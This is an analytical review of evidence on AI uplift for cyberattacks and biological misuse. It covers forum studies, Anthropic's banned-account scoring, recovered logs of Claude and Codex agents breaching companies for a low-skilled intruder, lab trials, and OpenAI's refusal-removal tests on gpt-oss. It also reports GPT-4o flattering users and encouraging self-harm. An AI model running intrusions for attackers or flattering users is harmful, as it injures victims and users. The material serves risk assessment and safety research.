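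The first version of the study, from March 2026, covers the period from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 10 December 2025. The researchers searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" and found 97,895 discussion threads. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 others.

The researchers chose some threads at random and others by topic, then used a language model to pick out those about AI-assisted coding and hacking. The model flagged only 2.7% of the threads, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. The researchers warn that anyone who read only the flagged threads would get a misleading picture, because forum members mostly used AI for other things.

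Skilled programmers used chatbots where they had previously pasted code from websites, searched for error messages and consulted cheat sheets. Most of their success stories came from day jobs and hobbies. ChatGPT did better than ready-made code for one user who already knew exactly what he needed. He had tried ten published scripts for listing his emails, and none did what he wanted, but the one ChatGPT wrote worked the first time.

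Novices got much less out of chatbots. Forum members explained that a beginner can't tell which part of a program has broken and so can't ask the chatbot to fix it. Ready-made scripts already worked and were easier to use. Their makers sold them at first, then often gave them away once they became less effective.

There had also been a craze for "dark AI", chatbots advertised as having no restrictions. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access but no significant evidence that beginners had built working tools with them. The makers of one product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

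AI made more difference in schemes that were already highly automated, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running social media bots and some romance scams. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of using agents to run botnets or booter services. Their explanation is that a lack of coding skill was not holding these businesses back, much as a lack of malware was not holding back bank theft when Zeus leaked.

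Forum posts are only indirect evidence about attacks. The archive covers forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out private groups. People with a profitable method also have a reason to keep it quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would soon have led to guides and tools for sale, as earlier methods did.

That is a reasonable argument against a large, widespread change, but a lack of forum discussion is hard to interpret. Discussion of AI-written articles declined steadily after an early peak, and the researchers think people may have stopped needing advice because the method worked. The same could be true of coding, since people who can ask a chatbot have less need to ask a forum.

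A later version of the study adds data up to 10 July 2026, including 575 threads that the researchers read closely. AI-assisted coding, especially with Claude, had become normal on the forums since January. AI still helped mostly with general programming, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Members often announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from the project.

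### Anthropic's score for banned accounts

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, which is more direct evidence about attacks than forum conversations are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

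They gave each account a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 0–35 | Intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection |
| The model's contribution | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how much the interface allows a user to automate |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

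The score adds its parts, whereas the usual formula for expected harm multiplies its factors. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, but Anthropic knows of no victim. The account might receive 30 points for the person, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact. The total is 60, but multiplying the three numbers would give zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because Anthropic wants to notice such an account before there is a victim. They accept that the result does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

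The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The share could also rise without any increase in the number of attackers. Most of the rise probably came from accounts rated medium risk. In an earlier, eleven-month version of the data, fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts were rated high or critical, according to the blog post *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst* (2026).

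The score separates the model's contribution from the person's skill, but it doesn't measure marginal risk. A model that writes a piece of malware gets the same score whether or not the user could have downloaded an equivalent.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) supplies part of the missing comparison, using data that Anthropic provided. In the median case of AI-assisted malware development, 55 known pieces of malware already did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of the cases involved a technique with at most one known example. Nearly all this help therefore duplicated something that already existed. But Verizon did not test whether the people asking could have found one of the existing programs, got it to work and adapted it to their target.

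Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The score mainly reflects what people asked for and what it might lead to, so a beginner who asks for help with an advanced attack can score highly and still fail. The weak correlation therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the forum study. Claude also graded skill from each person's prompts and use of tools, so a beginner who had borrowed an expert's tools might have looked more skilled than he was.

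Anthropic can study only the attackers it catches among its own users, so an attacker who switches to an open-weight model disappears from the data. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, which probably left out people who tried Claude briefly and gave up.

The highest-scoring attacker, with the full 100 points, ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attacker connected Claude to freely available security-testing tools and had it run much of the operation, which broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. The attacker used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The tools were already public, and Claude added the labour of operating them, deciding what to try next and dealing with unexpected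 obstacles.

### An intruder who gave vague instructions

The attacker in that campaign was capable. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a case from early 2026 in which the intruder seems to have known far less. He had broken into a server and was using Claude, and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, to attack other organisations from it. The server's owner discovered him and copied his files, which included the logs of more than 1,000 sessions.

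Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker whose instructions to Claude could be as short as "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and collected data. Files on his server documented breaches of at least 14 companies. He had also carelessly used Claude to edit his CV on the same server.

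With a free exploit kit, he would have had to understand and adapt the code himself, which is where many forum novices got stuck. The agent did both for him. It probably added a lot beyond what ready-made tools offer without AI, although nobody knows what he could have done with those tools alone.

The AI models the intruder used may have contributed little beyond what other models could have. They were Claude Opus 4.5 and a version of GPT-5.2, which were no longer the newest models when OALABS Research published its findings. OALABS thinks a less restrictive model, such as the Chinese-made Kimi, could probably have done the same work. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) says the intruder could now "easily" get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model.

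Neither claim comes from repeating the attacks with another model. Attackers' choices suggest that the alternatives are not perfect substitutes. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models, even though open-weight ones were available. They may have found the closed models better or just more convenient. This intruder didn't have to pay, since he had stolen a software developer's Claude installation.

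Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth, and he eventually got a list of ways to profit from it, but he still needed to find a buyer or get a victim to pay. Forum members with finished AI projects had the same problem. The companies suffered a breach either way, but an intruder who can't profit is less likely to continue, and fewer people will copy him.

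OALABS learned of this case because the intruder was careless and somebody noticed him. A single case proves that a person with little apparent skill can break into companies with an agent's help, but we can't tell from it how many others tried and failed.

### The gap between skill and ability

*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay on Schneier on Security, places such cases in a longer history. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Such an attack would have required skill. Later, "script kiddies" could do damage without that skill by using tools they didn't understand. The essay argues that AI is now dramatically widening this gap between skill and ability.

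It also argues that doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but few of them do, partly because their long training also teaches them professional ethics. Somebody who gets the same ability from a chatbot has had no such training. If this is right, AI raises the success rate of existing criminals and also makes harm possible for people who are less restrained than those who were already capable of it.

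However, free tools have let unskilled attackers, known as script kiddies, carry out attacks for decades, so the marginal question is how much further AI reduces the need for skill. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, a 2026 study of AI logs that attackers accidentally exposed, suggests that skill still matters a great deal. Novices could build malicious programs that technically worked but had little ability to fix or improve them. Advanced users built far more capable systems.

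One of the novices had AI write software for DDoS attacks and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. He relied on the model for every fix. Its responses included more objections as his purpose became clear, but by then it had produced the basic program.

Another person in the logs knew a lot about sending bulk email but little about programming. He had AI build and run an entire mailing system, often with instructions as brief as "u do it". The system kept breaking, and much of the AI's work was repairing its own earlier changes. But he knew enough about email to notice when the AI's reports were implausible. People like him, who are neither novices nor expert hackers, may gain the most from AI because it supplies the one skill they lack.

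The best comparison between ready-made tools and AI comes from a controlled experiment. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with its owner's permission. They paired the testers, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network from a computer running Kali, a version of Linux that comes with many hacking tools. The group without AI is therefore the relevant baseline, because its members already had ready-made tools.

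The testers with AI found more genuine weaknesses, reached more machines and more often got into the internal part of the network, though the highest individual score came from somebody without AI. AI helped testers who already had tools and experience, but the same agent failed to get into any internal machine when Yu and colleagues let it work alone. The experiment included no complete beginners, so it can't show whether AI would help them.

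### Different dates and different questions

Some of the disagreement between the forum study and the OALABS case comes from their dates. According to Uren, Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in mid-December. The first set of forum data ends on 10 December, so it could hardly show what novices would do with either model.

But the additional data runs to July 2026, months after both models came out, and Hughes and colleagues still concluded that only people with existing skills were using AI coding tools effectively. Both accounts can be right, because Hughes and colleagues were describing the typical forum member, while OALABS was describing one person who succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 novices try an AI agent and 20 of them do as well as the OALABS intruder. The forums would fill with complaints from the 99.8% who failed, but the 20 who succeeded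 would have breached 280 companies.

A small rate of success can therefore add a lot of harm, and none of these sources measures that rate. Forum researchers don't know how many attacks their subjects carried out, Anthropic doesn't know what people do outside its services, and OALABS and Cisco Talos have only the logs they happened to obtain.

The sources disagree more directly about safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that the restrictions on AI models slow novices down. By late 2024, forum members were complaining that workarounds rarely lasted more than a week or so. But Cisco Talos found that the restrictions gave little protection, and the OALABS intruder's two agents recorded only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions.

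Selection also explains part of the difference, because people post on forums when they are stuck, whereas the recovered logs come from people who got far enough to leave something worth studying. The type of request matters too. The OALABS intruder's requests resembled those of legitimate security testers, whom AI companies want their models to help. Safeguards may stop a novice who openly asks for malware but do little against an attack that looks like ordinary security work.

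All the evidence from criminals also predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British authorities have reported since September 2026.

### Why weakly defended organisations may bear most of the added risk

If AI mainly helps people carry out known attacks more often, it should do the most damage where known attacks still work. One recent campaign fits this description. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an attacker, or possibly a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through login pages that the devices' owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check of the user's identity, and did not exploit any flaw in the devices themselves.

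Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. He used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, and he stole the complete password databases of several organisations. But he failed at almost everything beyond the simplest methods. He wrote in his notes that targets had installed patches or closed the connections he needed. When he met good defences, he moved on to an easier target.

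AWS concludes that AI gave him a scale that would previously have required a larger and more skilled team, though nobody has measured this. Guessing weak passwords on a huge number of devices doesn't require AI, since Mirai did it without AI in 2016. AI probably contributed more to the later work, such as sorting the stolen settings and planning how to move through each network.

Florêncio and Herley's formula for the profit from an attack suggests why this kind of help could matter more than free malware. An agent can reduce the cost of each target, whereas a leaked kit saves only the one-time cost of the software. In the earlier example of the dogs' names, the thief lost money at 10 cents a name even with free software. If AI cuts the cost to 2 cents a name, the thief spends $20,000 on the names and $10,000 on the software, takes in $50,000, and makes a $20,000 profit.

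Cheaper labour could therefore expose people and small organisations that were not worth attacking before, without making attackers any better at defeating strong defences. One reader of the Schneier on Security essay made the related point that defences that stop one script kiddie will stop any number of them, and that an organisation one can enter is open to the rest.

This applies to attackers limited to simple methods. Skilled attackers also gain from AI, and the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed targeted governments and infrastructure. Weak defences are also common. Verizon reports that in 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities it tracked, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and even an organisation with good security in general can be an easy target during those weeks.

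## Biology trials that compare AI users with internet users

Records left by cybercriminals rarely show what the same people could have done without AI. Biology researchers have tested this directly by randomly assigning people to use either an AI model and the internet or only the internet, then giving both groups the same tasks.

If the model only repeats public information, the AI group and the internet-only group should do equally well, because the internet-only group can look everything up. Any difference is what the model adds, including its help with finding, understanding and adapting public information. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the internet is the right comparison because it is the easiest alternative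 to access. But the internet is also full of contradictory advice, and a web page can't help someone who gets stuck.

An internet-only group provides a pre-AI baseline, since researchers block even the AI summaries in search results.

### Two studies from 2024

The research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023.

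OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly over the internet, and that the improvement was not statistically significant. Both studies assessed only what people wrote.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

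The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. It could also use GPT-5 from August.

The five tasks were handling liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the middle three tasks, which represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

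Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Most of the other results favored the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. This difference was statistically significant, but excluding people who gave up loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

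After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. The true rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. If AI had doubled the odds, the AI group would have had nine or ten successes instead of about five, a difference that is hard to distinguish from luck.

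A trial needs more participants to detect a doubling of the success rate when success is rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one novice in 1,000 could complete a dangerous project with the internet and two in 1,000 could do it with AI. A trial would need roughly 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No laboratory could run that trial, yet a doubling would matter a great deal if each success could kill thousands of people.

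The 2025 data are still informative about very large effects, because they make a fivefold uplift unlikely for novices using the models of that summer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Other users might have benefited more from the same models. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less confident that the models were helping, while internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped them. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have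 changed the result.

Trained people might gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and notice a wrong answer. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 with GPT-4 and the students' by 0.25, though neither increase was statistically significant. A trained person also starts closer to success, so a little help could be enough. The 2025 trial can't test this because it excluded anyone with much experience.

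The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so a novice working alone would probably succeed less often than even these figures suggest. But the trial did not test any help that AI might give with obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it may understate the benefit of AI.

### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

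Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If a shortage of this skill is the main limit on laboratory work, better written advice will add little, just as free malware did little for thieves while they were short of money mules. Some readers thought the 2025 trial confirmed this.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

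According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The original analysis had made nearly all the failures seem to come from the practical work, because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones and only 12 finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right.

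| | Original analysis | Analysis of notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| People who requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a correct plan for the practical work | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a correct plan | 21% | 41% |

The models had often given wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The practical work could still hold people back, since 17 of the 29 people with a correct plan failed anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more capable, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% success rate suggests.

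*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026), goes further, arguing that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The internet-only group's results partly support this. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of that group managed it without one. Similarly, a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people found no uplift on basic laboratory tasks because everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI.

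If novices can learn such skills from videos, the absolute risk is higher than the argument from tacit knowledge implies. But the marginal risk from AI on those tasks is smaller, because novices can already learn them online.

### Larger gains on written tasks

AI has helped novices much more with questions and computer work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computer task each, with or without AI. The models again included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

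AI users did better than internet users on seven of the eight sets, with an overall accuracy of over 17% compared with about 5%. The AI users also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

The one exception was a long virology task for which Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper it was based on. Internet users scored 0.58 and AI users 0.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading exercise. If so, much of AI's benefit elsewhere comes from finding the right public source and recognizing that it is the right one. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some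 models refused to help.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a similar result. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, compared with an internet-only group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. For example, if 40% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 76% in the AI group, less than twice the internet group's rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if success was rare. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 for accuracy is also a ratio of odds,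 and their accuracy rates differ by a factor of about 3.4.

Studies of attack planning, a broader written task, have conflicting results. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The AI model they tested was not yet public. In biology, 45 people used only the internet, 45 planned with only the internet and then revised their plans with AI, and 49 had AI from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

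Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, but their test was strict. They counted uplift as material only if AI improved both new and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale, and both improvements were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A clear gain on written tasks does not settle whether AI helps people do the laboratory work. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet novices who had o3 in the laboratory barely improved. The studies by Hong and Zhang used many of the same models, so better AI in one study can't explain why their results differ. Somebody with a good plan still has to obtain materials, carry out the steps, notice what has gone wrong and keep going for weeks.

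The AI Security Institute checked some AI-written instructions in a laboratory. This shows that the instructions can work, but not that a novice could follow them. Transformer reports that the institute's internal studies found that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Showing uplift would require a comparison with novices who used only the internet, because some people in the 2025 trial succeeded without AI.

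### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Developers have had to act before the practical evidence was available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, including measures against theft of the model's parameters and automatic filters that block a narrow class of dangerous content (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

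In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude without its safeguards. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those who used only the internet.

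Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 would enable an attack. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education, and called the decision precautionary. Under that rule, a null result justifies weaker safeguards only if it is precise enough to exclude a dangerous effect. A trial with ten people in each group can't do that, and even the later laboratory trial with 153 people could not exclude a doubling. (Anthropic compared its model with the internet, whereas OpenAI judged its open-weight gpt-oss models later that year against existing open models.)

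Epoch AI, a research group, found no strong evidence in the existing tests that AI lets amateurs develop biological weapons, but it still considered Anthropic largely justified in using filters. That position is reasonable when the possible harm is so large and the filters affect few legitimate users.

Amazon's trial found material uplift only for radiological attacks, so the company trained the model not to give that kind of help and updated its content filters before wider release. When it repeated the test, the modified model no longer exceeded the limits.

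## OpenAI's gpt-oss release of 2025, judged against existing open models

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anthropic and Amazon can still change the safeguards on their models because the models run on servers they control, but OpenAI gave up that control over the gpt-oss models when it released them. It justified the decision partly by saying that other open models were already about as capable.

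### Why nobody can undo a weight release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because existing copies keep working whatever OpenAI does. That model had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Users can also remove any filter supplied with the weights (the trained parameters) or retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and OpenAI can't see their prompts.

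OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back".

A developer of an open model therefore has to consider the most harmful version someone else could make. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from two families of open models and found that dangerous capabilities increased substantially, and more so in larger models. Testing how often the original version refuses would not detect this increase.

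The developer also has to consider how long a mistake would last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model leads to 20 extra attacks a month. If the model is closed and the developer withdraws it after two months, it adds 40 attacks. If it is open, the developer can't withdraw it, and the attacks continue. But if another company would have released an equally useful open model a year later anyway, the first release adds 240 attacks, all in that first year. Other open models limit the added harm only from the date when they become available.

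### The worst case that OpenAI tested

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) examines how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. It assumes the attacker has technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could retrain the model but not build an equally good one from scratch.

The researchers then simulated an attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. They further trained one version in biology and in using a web browser, and another on problems from hacking competitions. OpenAI did not release either version.

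The researchers used two baselines, one closed and one open. The closed baseline was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the capability level at which its safety framework requires strong safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper estimate of what someone could get by tricking the public version. The open baseline was three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

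Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. This is also a reason for caution about absolute risk, because nobody can withdraw the baseline models either if they turn out to be more dangerous than anyone thought.

### Small differences in biology and hacking

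The table shows how the version trained in biology performed.

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open models | Against the expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | About equal | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below 80% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below 54% |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three | Above 20% |
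| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Better than all three | Below 36.4% |

(On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts it 1.2 points behind. Some of the tests have margins of error of several points, so the order means little.)

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, neither of which is specific to gpt-oss. In separate tests with SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

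Extra training in hacking barely improved gpt-oss. The retrained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level competition problems, and no model completed a simulated attack on a network unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional problem to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

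OpenAI had also tried a safeguard that might keep working after release. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data and used roughly half as much data from several biology datasets. gpt-oss still did as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so these changes had no visible effect. Casper and colleagues cite other teams whose filtering significantly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, so the result may depend on how a developer filters the data.

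### How the results entered the decision

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then moved from absolute to marginal capability and asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to" the decision to release.

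In the laboratory trial that summer, novices with o3 and similar models showed no clear uplift on the core tasks, which is broadly consistent with the first conclusion. OpenAI did not have that result when it released gpt-oss.

A finding of High would presumably have stopped the release, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from such models, and anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards. But outsiders don't know exactly what counts as High. METR (2025) reviewed the test methods before the release and asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria. The company replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. It also gave no figure for a significant advance over other open models, so outsiders can't tell how large a lead over Kimi K2 it would have considered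 too large.

METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It looked only at the testing, and OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations that it received from METR and other outside reviewers. (OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements after a competitor's release, but it had no need of that clause for a model it had judged to be below High.)

### What equal scores leave out

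Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, but they compared models only on capability test scores. They acknowledged that models could also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain and in how often they make things up.

OpenAI's name recognition and the models' ease of use probably increased the marginal risk. OpenAI was far better known to the general public than the Chinese developers, so some people who had never heard of Kimi K2 would have tried gpt-oss. The models were also easy to run. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single high-end graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many ordinary computers have. By comparison, Qwen3 Thinking has about twice as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. Two of Williams and colleagues' conditions for zero marginal risk, that users know about the alternative and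 can easily switch to it, may therefore not have held.

This argument has limits. The version that runs on an ordinary computer is the less capable one. People can use a larger open model through a hosting service without owning the hardware, although the host may see and block their requests. Three million downloads a month shows that gpt-oss was popular, but not how many of its users were attackers or how many of them would otherwise have used Qwen3.

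Unreliability, by contrast, makes a model less useful to an attacker. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz collected early reactions and concluded that the models were good at the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had targeted but had very little knowledge of the world. When one reader asked gpt-oss-120b who Mowshowitz was, it invented a different person, while Qwen3 got the broad outline right. In OpenAI's own test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer 78% of the time without a browser, compared with 75% for the closed o4-mini. A novice in a laboratory may not notice such errors, as the transcripts from the DNA task showed, so two models with equal scores may give attackers different amounts of help.

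The comparison was also uneven. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not its competitors, and they mostly tested the competitors without a browser. This probably made the other open models look weaker than an attacker could make them, and so overstated what gpt-oss added. But the researchers used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and a later attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Better methods would probably improve the other open models too, so this limitation weakens the judgement that gpt-oss was below High more than it weakens the comparison.

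None of the scores measures what an open model contributes to later models. Mowshowitz suspected that Chinese developers would use gpt-oss mainly as a source of training material. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models. A release that adds little risk directly could still help another developer build a more dangerous model sooner.

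### A baseline that rose during the tests

When OpenAI began its comparison, the main open baseline was DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI found in follow-up comparisons that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. These releases narrowed the gap without OpenAI making gpt-oss less capable, so its answer to the marginal question relied heavily on two models that were not available when the work started.

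OpenAI's comparison was out of date within a year. According to Raschka, who writes about model design, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with GLM-5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K2.5 when it published the model's test results in July 2026. That set included none of the three open models from OpenAI's study. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models were 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 has since come close to the strongest closed models.

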